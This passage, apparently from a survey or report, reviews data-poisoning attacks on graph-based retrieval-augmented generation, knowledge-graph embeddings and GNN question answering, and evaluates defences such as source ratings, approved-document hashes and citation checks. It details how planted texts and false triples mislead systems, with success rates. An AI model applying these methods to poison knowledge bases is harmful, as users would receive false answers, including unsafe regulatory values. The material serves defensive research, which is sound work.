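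Some of that drop comes just from averaging over a longer text. If the history were as improbable as the claim, the perplexity would still fall from 100 to 10. Neither GraphRAG nor LightRAG ranks facts by perplexity, so the calculation doesn't show that the planted text will be retrieved. Removing the history gives better evidence of its effect. On questions about little-known novels, the success rate with LightRAG fell from 63.3% to 36.6% in local search and from 50.7% to 29.3% in global search. Local search looks for particular entities and relations, while global search works from broader themes.

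Chen and colleagues compared KEPo with three other attacks on MuSiQue and on two collections from a benchmark for graph-based systems, one of novels and one of cancer treatment guidelines. GPT-4o wrote KEPo's texts and judged the answers, but Chen and colleagues don't name the model that generated the answers in this comparison. An attack counted as successful only if the response supported the planted answer and contained nothing that conflicted with it. The table gives average success rates across the three collections. CorruptRAG is a refinement of PoisonedRAG that needs only one text per question.

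| Attack | GraphRAG, global | GraphRAG, local | LightRAG, global | LightRAG, local | HippoRAG 2 | Plain text search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 10.7 | 40.1 | 27.2 | 33.1 | 45.6 | 79.8 |
| CorruptRAG | 18.7 | 54.1 | 42.3 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 79.9 |
| GragPoison | 10.7 | 53.8 | 36.9 | 49.1 | 46.9 | 79.5 |
| KEPo | 31.7 | 72.2 | 50.3 | 65.3 | 61.7 | 79.8 |
| KEPo, linked | 33.1 | 73.1 | 52.1 | 67.0 | 62.8 | 80.8 |

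All the attacks did about equally well on plain text search, so the differences between them come from how well the false claims survive when the system uses a graph. KEPo had the highest average on every graph-based system.

The last row shows a version for attackers with several targets. It finds planted answers that resemble one another, takes the best-connected node from each story and adds invented relations between those nodes. This should create one large false community that ranks higher than several small ones, but it raised the average success rate by only one or two points. It also added one point on plain text search, which has no communities, so even this small gain may have little to do with the graph.

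### A test on building regulations

The attacks above were all tested by their designers, mostly on questions about encyclopedic facts, novels or medicine. Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), compared a text-level and a graph-level attack on one system under the same rules. The thesis fixed its hypotheses and statistical tests before the first attack.

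The target was a LightRAG system built on official guidance on building regulations in England. DeepSeek V4 Flash extracted the graph, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered the questions. The graph had 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations, so the average entity had nearly four edges, far more than in the graphs that Liang and colleagues attacked. The 150 questions were about required values, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and the attacker tried to replace each value with a less safe one.

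The text-level attack followed PoisonedRAG. The graph-level attack adapted GragPoison by planting rival claims about entities that appear in more than one part of the regulations. Both attacks used five passages per question. An attack succeeded on a question if, in at least two of three runs, the answer contained the planted value, contained none of the required values and was not a refusal.

| | Text-level attack | Graph-level attack |
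|---|---|---|
| Successes, all 150 questions | 33 (22%) | 22 (15%) |
| Successes, 60 questions with an entity shared between targets | 11 | 9 |
| Successes, 83 other questions | 20 | 13 |
| Answers with the true value missing | 61% | 51% |

The second and third rows leave out seven questions for which no graph-level attack could be built; the first row counts these as failures. The thesis predicted that the graph-level attack would do better, because a false claim about a shared entity can affect several questions. It did worse overall, and slightly worse even where targets shared an entity. A difference of 11 to 9 could easily be chance, and the overall difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study. The results therefore don't prove that the text-level attack is stronger, but they don't support the idea that attacking shared relations is more effective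 on this system.

One likely reason is that LightRAG gave the generator original passages as well as facts from the graph. The text-level attack copied each question into its passages, so the passages were easy to retrieve. Even with one planted passage per question, all 450 answers cited it. Planting more passages helped by increasing their share of the evidence. With five, they made up about 42% of the references in an answer, up from 22% with one. An attacker who can get a persuasive passage to the generator gains less from also changing the graph.

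The false claims also reached the generator through the graph's descriptions of entities and relations, which the extraction model had written. For two questions, He recorded everything the generator received while a filter blocked the planted passages themselves, and the false claim appeared in these descriptions in all six recordings. The descriptions merge material from several documents without noting which document each statement came from.

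The graph-level attack was also weaker than the original GragPoison in that its passages didn't claim that a rule had changed. They argued about where the rule applied, to keep the comparison between the two levels clean. In Liang and colleagues' tests, claiming a recent change added 18 points on average.

A smaller experiment in the thesis planted an invented 2026 amendment for each of three rules and asked about each rule six times across two collections. All 18 answers repeated the false value and stated that the amendment had replaced the original rule. None counted as a successful attack, because they also mentioned the original value. The scoring rated ten correct and eight partly correct, although a builder who followed any of them would use the wrong number.

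### Why the success rates differ so much

GragPoison's published success rates range from 6.7% to 98.4%. Both extremes come from tests on the same simplified version of Microsoft GraphRAG, so the gap isn't due to software quality.

Scoring accounts for part of the difference in reported success rates. In the thesis, the text-level attack succeeded on 22% of questions if the planted value had to replace the true one, but the true value was missing from 61% of answers. The attack doesn't explain the whole gap between those figures, since about 13% of the questions lacked a fully correct answer before it. In their main results, Liang and colleagues use the looser kind of measure and count any wrong answer as a success. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the response gives the planted answer and doesn't contradict it. When they also excluded questions that the system had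 missed before the attack, KEPo's average success rate on GraphRAG's local search fell from 72.2% to 63.1%.

The search mode can matter even more. On MuSiQue, Chen and colleagues found that GragPoison succeeded on 80.2% of questions with GraphRAG's local search and 6.7% with its global search. They suggest that global search rarely selects the false text because a small amount of it can't dominate a summary of a whole community. That may be right for GraphRAG, but their measurements suggest a different explanation for LightRAG. On the cancer guidelines, KEPo's text appeared among the top ten results for more questions in global search (78.2%) than in local search (69.1%), yet the attack succeeded less often (42.5% against 57.4%). The generator must have used the false text less often when it arrived with broader material.

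Results also change with the documents. With the search mode, scoring and attack held constant, GragPoison's success rate fell from 80.2% on MuSiQue to 28.7% on the cancer guidelines. The guidelines cover the same treatments repeatedly, and many answers are long lists, so a response can easily include something that conflicts with the planted answer. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), a study of systems that search text directly, argues that the subject of the documents should be treated as the main security variable. These results support that view for graphs too, so a rate measured on encyclopedia questions is a poor estimate for a collection of contracts or safety rules.

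The choice of generator made less difference, at least among models of similar age. Chen and colleagues ran KEPo on LightRAG with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and its success rates with the four models differed by at most five points for each collection and search mode. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which answered the questions in the thesis, is newer than all four and may be harder to mislead, but nobody has run the older tests with it.

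Finally, an attack can perform worse when other researchers reimplement it. Chen and colleagues reimplemented GragPoison with one planted text per question, whereas Liang and colleagues had planted three versions of each false relation and five supporting texts. The reimplementation did no better on average than CorruptRAG, an attack designed for plain text search, on any of the graph-based systems. The thesis found the same pattern with its own adaptation. Both versions omitted something that mattered in the original tests, so their results may understate GragPoison's effectiveness. But the evidence that an effective attack must target the graph's relations comes mainly from the people who designed such attacks, and a tester with limited time should try a well-written text attack first.

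## Systems that answer from learned vectors of the graph

The attacks described so far change what a system finds when it searches a graph or a set of documents. Some systems instead learn a vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for every entity and relation in advance. They answer a question by calculating which entity's vector is closest to a point computed from the question, without searching the graph. Other systems retrieve part of the graph and run a neural network over it to score the possible answers.

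### How one triple moves another answer

TransE, a simple embedding model from 2013, treats a relation as a step from the head entity to the tail entity. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, write its score for a triple as

$$f(s, r, o) = -\lVert \mathbf{e}_s + \mathbf{e}_r - \mathbf{e}_o \rVert$$

where $\mathbf{e}_s$, $\mathbf{e}_r$ and $\mathbf{e}_o$ are the vectors of the head, relation and tail. The best possible score is 0, when the step leads exactly to the tail. To find a missing tail, the system adds the first two vectors and ranks every entity by its distance from that point. This is link prediction, and it can supply facts that the graph lacks.

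Training makes the triples in the graph score higher than made-up ones, so each triple pulls its entities' vectors towards positions that fit it. Suppose the same position for Manchester's vector best fits all $n$ of its true triples, and the position that best fits the false triple (Manchester, located in, England) is a distance $d$ away. If training minimises the sum of squared distances to these positions and every other vector stays fixed, the false triple moves Manchester's vector by $d/(n+1)$. This is half of $d$ with one true triple and 1% of $d$ with 99.

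In practice, the neighbours move too. Let $u_M$ and $u_F$ be the distances that Manchester and *Manchester by the Sea* move. Suppose the true triples fitted exactly before the edit, and that Massachusetts, England, Kenneth Lonergan and all the relations keep their vectors. Training then minimises

$$u_M^2 + (d - u_M)^2 + (u_F - u_M)^2 + u_F^2$$

The four terms come from the triples that link Manchester to Massachusetts, Manchester to England, the film to Manchester, and the film to its director. The solution is $u_M = 0.4d$ and $u_F = 0.2d$, so the film moves half as far as the town, although nobody edited a triple about the film.

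That movement can change what the model predicts about the film. In an invented example where $d$ is 10, suppose the model's estimate of the film's country of production lies 1 unit from the United States and 4 units from the United Kingdom, in opposite directions. If the film moves 2 units towards the United Kingdom, these distances become 3 and 2, so the model predicts the United Kingdom instead.

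Deleting a triple removes its influence on the entity's vector. The remaining triples then determine the vector's position, which may be the same as before or quite different.

### Attacks on predicted links

In *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, an early study of such attacks, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) chose 100 true facts missing from the training data and tried to make a retrained model rank them lower. For each fact, their method finds which way to move an entity's vector to lower the fact's score most, then picks the edits that should push the vector furthest in that direction. These edits can be direct, changing triples that contain an entity from the targeted fact, or indirect, changing triples of an entity one hop away.

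They tested three models on FB15k (from Freebase) and WN18 (from WordNet, a graph of English word meanings). The table shows how often TransE ranked the correct entity in the top ten.

| Edits | FB15k, edits per fact | FB15k, attack | FB15k, random edits | WN18, edits per fact | WN18, attack | WN18, random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | – | 70% | – |
| Direct additions | 8 | 42% | 46% | 6 | 53% | 68% |
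| Direct deletions | 4 | 37% | 54% | 1 | 26% | 71% |
| Indirect additions | 60 | 47% | 50% | 20 | 67% | 71% |
| Indirect deletions | 20 | 44% | 50% | 5 | 68% | 74% |

Indirect edits lowered the figure by only two to five points, even with up to 60 edits per fact. Random deletions raised it by as much as five points, so some of the indirect effect may be noise. An edit's influence can travel through the graph, but these results suggest it fades quickly.

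Zhang and colleagues say the attacks worked better on WN18 than on FB15k because entities in WN18 have fewer triples. The large effect of a single deletion is probably also due to WN18's pairs of inverse relations. The dataset often stores the same fact in both directions, so deleting the reverse copy removes the best evidence for the target.

Bhardwaj and colleagues exploited such regularities by adding triples. They used three patterns:

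- **Symmetry:** if one person is married to another, the reverse is also true.
- **Inversion:** if Karl owns an account, the account is owned by Karl.
- **Composition:** two relations in a row imply a third, as when a film's location and that location's state give the state where the crew shot the film.

The attacker picks a wrong answer and adds triples that imply it, without adding the wrong answer itself. To promote England over Massachusetts as Manchester's location, a symmetry attack would add (England, located in, Manchester). A person would immediately see that this triple is absurd, but DistMult, another embedding model, multiplies the three vectors together and so gives a triple the same score in both directions. Raising the score of the added triple therefore raises the score of (Manchester, located in, England) by the same amount.

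The attacker in these tests knew everything about the model and added at most one such triple for each of the target's two entities. The main measure was mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct entity always comes first. On WN18RR, a version of WN18 without the inverse relations, the best symmetry attack lowered DistMult's score from 0.90 to 0.57, while random edits near the same entities lowered it only to 0.86. On FB15k-237, a more densely connected graph, the attack lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.46.

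TransE was less predictable. The best symmetry attack lowered its score on WN18RR from 0.36 to 0.24, but random edits caused two thirds of that drop. Another version of the symmetry attack raised the score to 0.57, and all three composition attacks raised it to at least 0.53. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the added composition patterns helped TransE with every triple, including the attack's targets. An attacker who couldn't retrain a copy of the model couldn't tell that an attack had raised the score.

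### False facts combined with altered queries

Embedding systems can also answer questions with several steps and conditions. A security analyst might ask how to mitigate the malware that targets BusyBox, a software package, and launches denial-of-service attacks. The system applies a learned transformation for each relation to the vectors of BusyBox and the attack type. It combines the two results into an estimate of the malware, applies another transformation to reach the mitigation, and returns the entities nearest to the result.

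In *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Xi, Pang and colleagues (2021) combined two attacks on these systems, adding false facts near the entities named in the query and misleading conditions to the query itself. An attacker can influence a query without access to the analyst's computer. For example, a malware author can make a program show extra behaviour, which the analyst then includes in the search.

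The paper reports a success rate of over 99% in both cyber-security and drug research, but its detailed results support this for only one type of query. With up to 100 false facts and two extra conditions, the planted answer's mean reciprocal rank reached 0.99 for questions about which software vulnerability an attacker had used, but only 0.58 for questions about how to fix the vulnerability. In the drug tests, the share of queries in which the planted answer ranked first rose by only 46 and 40 percentage points.

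*On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) extended the tests to more graphs. The table shows how often the planted answer appeared in the top five answers.

| Query | No attack | False facts | Altered query | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability | 5% | 55% | 63% | 71% |
| Fix for a vulnerability | 4% | 59% | 70% | 72% |
| Medical diagnosis | 2% | 37% | 42% | 52% |
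| Medical treatment | 10% | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| Freebase | 0% | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| WordNet | 0% | 50% | 85% | 86% |

The treatment result is less alarming than it looks because the attack planted a plausible answer, throat lozenges, for queries that mention a sore throat. The Freebase result is more striking because the attack planted an unrelated answer, *The Communist Manifesto*, for queries about the degree of Doctor of Medicine.

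In the 2021 cyber-security tests, altering the query alone could not produce a chosen answer, but in the drug tests it raised the share of queries with the planted answer ranked first by 22 and 14 points. The later method builds the extra conditions backwards from the planted answer instead of searching near the true answer. This probably explains why altered queries also worked on cyber-security in 2023.

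The attacker didn't need the exact graph or model. Xi and colleagues planned the 2023 attacks on a copy with 50% or 70% of the target's facts and trained their own model on it. The attack was much weaker when their model was a different type from the target's. In that case, the combined attack increased how often the planted answer ranked in the top five by 34 points instead of 66 for vulnerabilities, and by 59 points instead of 87 for treatments.

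Queries with more conditions were harder to attack, because each true condition pulls the result back towards the right answer. Queries with longer chains of steps were easier to attack, because the system's errors accumulate with each step. Some attacks did worse with 200 false facts than with fewer, possibly because the facts interfered with one another.

### Newer attacks and uses

*LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to choose the edit and explain its choice. For each targeted fact, the model picked one triple to delete or one false triple to add from a list of candidates. In some tests, a tuned Llama 3 8B first narrowed down the list. On WN18RR, the chosen deletions lowered DistMult's mean reciprocal rank to 0.21, compared with 0.88 for random deletions. Additions had much less effect, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.92 for chosen additions and 0.97 for random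 ones.

An example in the paper suggests why deletion was so effective. The target was a link from "feverish" to "pyrexia", and the model deleted the same link in the opposite direction. On FB15k-237, where most facts have more support from their neighbours, the chosen deletions lowered DistMult's score to 0.65, only slightly below the 0.66 from random deletions.

Li and colleagues also describe attacks on embeddings that several organisations train together without pooling their graphs, where a participant can send false updates. In 2026, Wang and colleagues used embeddings to generate the false triples for their defence against theft. The scores that predict missing facts can therefore also help someone choose plausible false triples.

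### Rewording the question for ReaRev

ReaRev is a graph neural network that works on a subgraph retrieved for each question. Its entities exchange information with their neighbours over three rounds, guided by vectors that the network derives from the question. The network then scores each entity as a possible answer. In *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) tested the effect of changing the question but not the graph.

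The experiments used GNN-RAG, a complete question-answering system. An entity linker matches names in the question to Freebase, personalized PageRank selects a subgraph around them, ReaRev scores the candidate answers, and a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B writes the answer. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct reworded the CWQ questions, for instance by asking about an intermediate entity first or adding a true detail about that entity. A database query checked that the correct answer stayed the same.

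| Question | Subgraph | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 52.90% |
| Reworded | Original | 52.76% |
| Reworded | Newly retrieved | 0.68% |

Of the 52.22 points lost, 52.08 came from replacing the subgraph and only 0.14 from the new wording, which ReaRev handled well when it had the original evidence. The correct answer was still in 2,612 of the 3,531 new subgraphs, but ReaRev gave it only 24 times. Kumar and Mishra conclude that the answer was usually present without the path that led to it.

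Rewording probably didn't cause the whole loss. According to their analysis of a second test, the original subgraphs started from the correct entities, whereas the new ones started from entities that the linker chose. The linker found a correct starting entity for only about 57% of questions with either wording. This version of PageRank also doesn't use the wording once it has its starting entities, and the top starting entity was the same for both wordings in 97.5% of questions. There is no comparison that uses the original wording with a subgraph retrieved through the linker.

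In the second test, replacing a relation's name with a synonym lowered accuracy to 20.31%, a loss Kumar and Mishra attribute mainly to the change in starting entities. If that change alone lowers accuracy by about 32 points, the heavier rewording accounts for only about 20 of the 52 points lost.

The weakness also depends on how the system retrieves evidence. The same kind of rewording lowered scores by at most 6.9 points on MetaQA, where the system takes the whole neighbourhood around the starting entity. EPR-KGQA, which retrieves small patterns of connected facts, still answered 59.2% of the reworded CWQ questions correctly.

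A test of such a system should check that the subgraph contains a complete path to the answer, not just the answer itself. An attacker who edits the graph could exploit the same weakness by deleting a bridge, or pushing it out of the subgraph, while leaving the answer in place.

### Retraining, reach and readable paths

In a system that follows explicit paths, an edit to the graph can affect the answer to the next question. The same is true of ReaRev, which retrieves a new subgraph for each question. With stored embeddings, an edit has no effect until the operator retrains the model. Removing a false triple is subject to the same delay, because its influence stays in the vectors until the next training run.

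Retraining also makes attacks harder to measure. In the *LLMAtKGE* tests, all four models ranked every targeted fact first before the attack, so the mean reciprocal rank started at 1. After random deletions on FB15k-237, it fell to between 0.62 and 0.76. Much of that fall probably came from retraining, because a new run can rank borderline facts differently even on the same graph. A tester should therefore retrain several times on the unedited graph before attributing any damage to an attack.

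Embeddings have an advantage when facts are missing, because an embedding system can estimate where a path would have led, while a path-following system stops at a deleted bridge. When Xi and colleagues removed a quarter of the vulnerabilities from their 2023 graph and asked how to fix them, the system still ranked a correct answer in its top five for 78% of queries, compared with 91% when the vulnerabilities were present. An attacker may therefore have to delete more than the obvious bridge.

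Learned vectors leave the operator with no chain of facts to inspect. If RoG answers "the United Kingdom", someone can read its path and notice that Manchester is in the wrong country. TransE returns only a ranking of distances, and the false triple may mention neither the film nor the country in the answer. To confirm which triple caused the error, the operator would have to remove the suspected triples and retrain. A displayed path may not be the one the system used, as Raman and colleagues' experiments suggest, but the operator can still use it to decide which facts to check first.

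## Defences and what they cost

A readable path helps an operator trace a false fact after it has produced a wrong answer. Stopping the fact earlier is better, whether when it enters the graph, when the retriever selects it, or when the language model writes the answer. Hub penalties and question-based edge weights may lower the ranking of some planted edges, but they score edges by relevance without checking whether they are true.

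A drop in attack success means little unless tests also measure how many ordinary questions the system still answers correctly with the defence on, and how well the defence works against an attacker who knows about it. Most published tests leave out at least one of these measurements.

### Labelling doubtful sources

Liang and colleagues tested a simple defence against GragPoison, adding a trustworthiness rating to every passage before building the graph. Clean sources were rated 5 out of 5 and questionable ones 3 out of 5. On the MuSiQue questions, the attack's success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%, a much larger drop than any other defence in their paper achieved.

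The test assumed that the system already knew which sources to doubt, and even with these perfect ratings, nearly half of the attacks succeeded. A real operator would have to guess, and would sometimes give a low rating to an honest new supplier or a high one to a vandalised Wikipedia article. Liang and colleagues don't report how many correct answers the system lost by using the ratings, or how many it would lose if some were wrong.

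They also didn't test an attacker who knew about the labels. Because the rating was part of the passage's text, such an attacker could try adding a favourable rating to a planted document. Keeping the ratings in a separate field would prevent this. Liang and colleagues describe a fuller design in which the system attaches a rating to every entity, relation and summary, uses the ratings in retrieval, and has the generator express uncertainty when equally trusted sources disagree. Building it would require re-engineering GraphRAG and setting a rule for descriptions that merge a trusted document with a doubtful one.

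Dates are a riskier basis for trust. The literature review in He's thesis describes a 2026 protocol that uses timestamps and confidence to settle conflicts between relations before the relations enter the graph. GragPoison and KEPo both present the false fact as the more recent one, so a rule that prefers newer facts could help both attacks. The protocol would need to take its dates from a record the attacker can't write to, such as a log of when each document arrived.

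### Having a model vet each triple

An operator who can't rate the sources can check the extracted facts instead. In *Less is More*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a language model (Qwen3 235B) score the reliability of each triple, and removed those that scored below 0.2. They also merged similar entities until the graph had 40% fewer entities.

They then compared answers from the cleaned and original graphs, using LightRAG, HippoRAG and both of Microsoft GraphRAG's search modes on four collections of documents. A language model picked the better answer in each pair. For overall quality, it chose the cleaned graph's answer in 50.0% to 58.4% of comparisons. Merging entities contributed more to this result than removing triples. Answers could also win for qualities such as comprehensiveness and diversity, so the comparison doesn't show that they became more accurate.

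This test included no planted false facts, but the model should easily reject (Massachusetts, part of, United Kingdom), the kind of edge that Zhao and colleagues' insertion attack would add. The model is given only the triple, not the passage it came from, so it would probably accept (Manchester, located in, England) even when the passage is about a different Manchester. For a company's private records, the model has no knowledge to check the triples against, so it can reject only those that look implausible.

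Merging similar entities is risky because GragPoison chooses a false entity that resembles the true one, and aggressive merging could combine the two into a single node. The number of judgements required also limits the method. The podcast graph that Edge and colleagues built would need about 20,000, which is manageable, but Freebase would need 2.4 billion.

### True facts that no passage supports

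A stricter rule would accept an edge only if some text supports it. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, measured how many true facts such a rule would reject. They took WebQSP and CWQ questions, randomly deleted 20% or 40% of the important triples, and had two systems fill the gaps. Since they knew which triples they had deleted, they could check separately whether each proposed edge was correct and whether any text supported it.

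Between 76% and 96% of the correct edges had no supporting passage, even after a search of all 6,040 Wikipedia articles in the collection. For many facts in Freebase, no single passage names both entities, and a passage that does may be about something else. For example, the only text that seemed to support English being spoken in Cyprus mentioned James II of Cyprus.

Text support was also a poor guide to whether an edge was correct. In one test on CWQ with a narrower search, 96% of the correct edges and 96% of the incorrect ones had no text support.

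The systems were Generate-on-Graph, which fills a gap from the language model's memory, and Kang and colleagues' own TGComplete, which looks for the missing fact in text and leaves the gap if it can't find enough support. Both used Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows the results with 40% of the important triples deleted.

| | CWQ, Generate-on-Graph | CWQ, TGComplete | WebQSP, Generate-on-Graph | WebQSP, TGComplete |
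|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted edges that matched a deleted triple | 2.6% | 15.2% | 13.5% | 21.4% |
| Rejected edges that were correct | – | 24.4% | – | 50.2% |
| Exact match | 39.3% | 38.3% | 64.0% | 68.3% |

Neither difference in exact match was statistically significant, with 300 questions in each set. Rejecting true edges did little harm because most answers didn't depend on them. Between 95% and 97% of Generate-on-Graph's correct answers did not require any unsupported edge. TGComplete took about 1.6 times as long per question.

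The small loss of accuracy was for edges that a model proposed to fill gaps, and it may not carry over to edges already in the graph. If an operator deleted every stored edge that lacked a supporting passage, some questions would lose their only path to the answer.

In a graph built from documents, every extracted edge comes from some passage, so a false edge from a planted document arrives with text that supports it. A rule requiring supporting text would therefore accept GragPoison's false facts, while rejecting true facts in Freebase. Kang and colleagues conclude that text support establishes a fact's source but not its truth, though they did not test any attacks.

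TGComplete also checks for conflicts. It has a handwritten list of 15 relations that should have only one value, such as a person's place of birth, and rejects a candidate that would add a second value. If "located in" were on the list, the check would block the false edge from Manchester to England when the true edge was already there, but would block the true edge if the false one arrived first. It would miss the rewiring, because Manchester would still have only one location.

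### Going back to the text

When a false edge gets past these checks, the retriever can still look beyond the graph. A2RAG does this by returning to the original passages. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, add a rule for deciding when to do so. Their system, CS-RAG, splits the question into steps, finds candidate triples for each step, and converts their relevance scores into probabilities $p_c$. It then calculates the effective number of candidates:

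$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}$$

If one candidate clearly leads, this number is close to 1, and CS-RAG carries the candidates to the next step. If the number exceeds a threshold (1.5 for MuSiQue), CS-RAG stops following the graph at that point and retrieves passages instead. The invented probabilities below show how the rule would treat Manchester's location.

| Graph | Massachusetts | England | Effective number | What CS-RAG does |
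|---|---|---|---|---|
| False edge added, equal scores | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | retrieves passages |
| False edge added, England scores higher | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | carries both forward |
| Edge rewired | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | carries England forward |

The rule detects uncertainty, so it may catch a false edge that competes evenly with a true one, but not a false edge with no competitor. CS-RAG also gives the generator the source passages of the triples it follows, which adds some protection. If an attacker had rewired only the graph, the passage behind that edge might still place Manchester in Massachusetts. This protection is much weaker against planted documents, since the retrieved passages may come from them.

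Ma and colleagues tested CS-RAG on ordinary errors by corrupting or removing between 10% and 50% of the facts, either throughout the graph or close to the entities in the question. CS-RAG's F1 stayed nearly level while the other systems' scores fell. In another test, they built the graph with models of different quality. The table shows F1 with graphs from a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, and from GPT-4o mini. In the NeuroPath system, a language model selects and extends paths.

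| System | HotpotQA, small model's graph | HotpotQA, GPT-4o mini's graph | MuSiQue, small model's graph | MuSiQue, GPT-4o mini's graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | 22.8 | 64.7 | 17.6 | 42.2 |
| NeuroPath | 34.2 | 64.9 | 22.8 | 43.5 |
| CS-RAG | 66.4 | 69.8 | 41.9 | 45.1 |

Much of this stability probably comes from using the graph less. On MuSiQue, only 45% of steps passed the check. When Ma and colleagues lowered the threshold to 1.2, only 26% passed, while F1 rose from 45.1 to 47.9 and retrieval time rose from 6.3 to 8.8 seconds. If a system improves as it relies less on the graph, its operator has reason to compare it with plain text search before adding further defences.

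CS-RAG took 8.4 seconds per MuSiQue question at its normal setting with GPT-4o mini's graph, compared with 5.4 for HippoRAG 2. It was slightly faster than HippoRAG 2 on HotpotQA. With the small model's graph, CS-RAG took 10.7 seconds on MuSiQue because more steps needed passages. An attacker who knew the rule would try to make the false candidate score far above the others, and Ma and colleagues didn't test this.

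### Three defences on building regulations

Most defences have been tested alone. He's thesis tested three in every combination on the LightRAG system for English building regulations, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash writing the answers:

- **A list of approved documents.** The list stores a cryptographic hash of each document, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. The retriever ranks passages from approved documents far above the rest.
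- **A table of required values.** The system removes relations from the retrieved graph material if they contradict one of 145 values taken from the official text.
- **A citation check.** A small language model compares each sentence of the answer with the evidence it cites. If it can't confirm a sentence, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original document.

The test used 72 questions targeted by the graph-level attack and 78 others. In the table, a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

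| Defence | Attack success | Targeted questions refused | Targeted questions correct | Other questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Document list | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Table of values | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Citation check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Document list and citation check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

All three together also brought attack success to zero, but the system refused 79.6% of the targeted questions and answered only 16.7% correctly. The document list alone gave far more correct answers than the combinations that reached zero, so attack success rates are not enough to choose a defence.

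The citation check never found a contradiction. Every refusal happened because the model couldn't confirm a sentence, and these refusals were nearly as common on ordinary questions as on attacked ones. A planted passage supports the false answer that cites it, so checking an answer against its own evidence can't reveal that the evidence is false.

The table of values had no measurable effect. It covered only about half of the questions, and the attack mostly used claims about where a rule applied, without giving a number that could be checked against the table. The defence also left the planted passages in the prompt.

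Because the document list ignored content, it kept every planted passage from reaching the generator, however convincing the passage was. But a small design change, which made the filter search for suspicious passages along a different path through the graph, lowered accuracy on an unpoisoned graph by 32 percentage points.

A list of approved documents should also block genuine new documents that nobody has approved yet. One test of this used a real 2026 amendment and 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered three correctly without the amendment, 17 when the amendment was in the graph but not on the list, and 16 when it was also on the list. Blocking the amendment's passages did not reduce accuracy because its content still reached the generator through the graph's descriptions of entities and relations. Planted claims reached the generator the same way, and none of the attacks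 that still succeeded with the list in place cited a planted passage.

The thesis also tested an attacker who knew how the defences worked. One version rewrote the planted text to look more relevant and less unusual, another moved the false value to a quantity missing from the table, and a third placed a supporting sentence beside the false claim. None did better than the original attack. But the approved list was in place during this test, and no rewording can put a document on that list, so the test could reveal little about the other two defences. A separate test against the citation check alone also found no clear gain for the attacker.

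This attacker was limited in other ways. Each version wrote its text once and didn't revise it after seeing how the defence responded. None tried to exploit the graph's descriptions, a gap that He found only after running the main tests. The defences were also tested only against the graph-level attack, although the text-level attack had succeeded more often on the undefended system.

### Checking that nobody has changed the stored graph

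He recommends approving documents before indexing and recording the source of every graph description. Approval would keep unapproved text out of the graph. Neither measure would stop someone who edits the database afterwards, as Park and colleagues' attacker did.

Hashes can also help detect tampering with a finished graph. When the system finishes building the graph, it can hash every edge, community summary and stored score, then check each one again before using it. If somebody later changed Manchester's edge to point to England instead of Massachusetts, the hash would no longer match. The operator must keep the hashes, or the key that signs them, where a person with access to the database can't change them.

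Fingerprinting each edge separately doesn't reveal deletions, because a missing edge is never retrieved and so never checked. Detecting deletions requires a fingerprint of the complete set of edges. One study used such a fingerprint as a control, to confirm that the clean graph hadn't changed between attacks, but didn't test it as a defence.

The main drawback of fingerprinting is maintenance. According to Liang and colleagues, Microsoft GraphRAG has to rebuild its index when the documents change, so the operator would have to fingerprint everything again. Extraction varies between runs, so the new fingerprints wouldn't match the old ones even without an attack. A system that calculates PageRank for each question has no stored ranking to fingerprint, so the operator would have to protect the edges and weights used in the calculation.

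Fingerprint checks prove only that the graph has not changed since the system built it. If the system had already added a false edge from a planted document, that edge would also get a valid fingerprint.

### Checking each step of the reasoning

Hop-wise Guard, which Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues proposed in 2026, works while the system is reasoning. According to a literature review by He, it splits a question into ordered steps, looks for inconsistencies at each one, and removes the entities and relations that appear compromised.

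For *Manchester by the Sea*, the steps would be to find where the crew shot the film, which state that place is in, and which country the state belongs to. With the false edge added, the second step produces two locations for Manchester. A check at that point can catch the conflict before the system goes from England to the United Kingdom and gives a final answer that doesn't show where the error began. Checking every step adds work that grows with the length of the question.

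The approach works best when the true fact is still present and conflicts with the false one. After the rewiring, Manchester has only one location, and the steps from the film to the United Kingdom are consistent. The language model might detect the error using knowledge from its training, but not if the film were obscure. Attacks that cut true paths, such as the entity swaps in *LogicPoison* (2026), are therefore a harder test than attacks that only add facts. GragPoison could also make the approach less effective by leaving the true relation in place and adding an explanation of why a newer one has replaced it.

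### Training the model on damaged graphs

Another approach is to train the generator to cope with bad evidence. *DMI-RAG* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy) trained Qwen 7B this way, using added edges, deleted edges and changed relations.

The model is trained on responses based on clean and corrupted graphs, and learns to prefer those based on clean graphs. It also learns to represent a clean graph and a harmlessly altered copy as similar, and a corrupted copy as different. A second model generates the corruptions and learns to make them more confusing as the first model improves.

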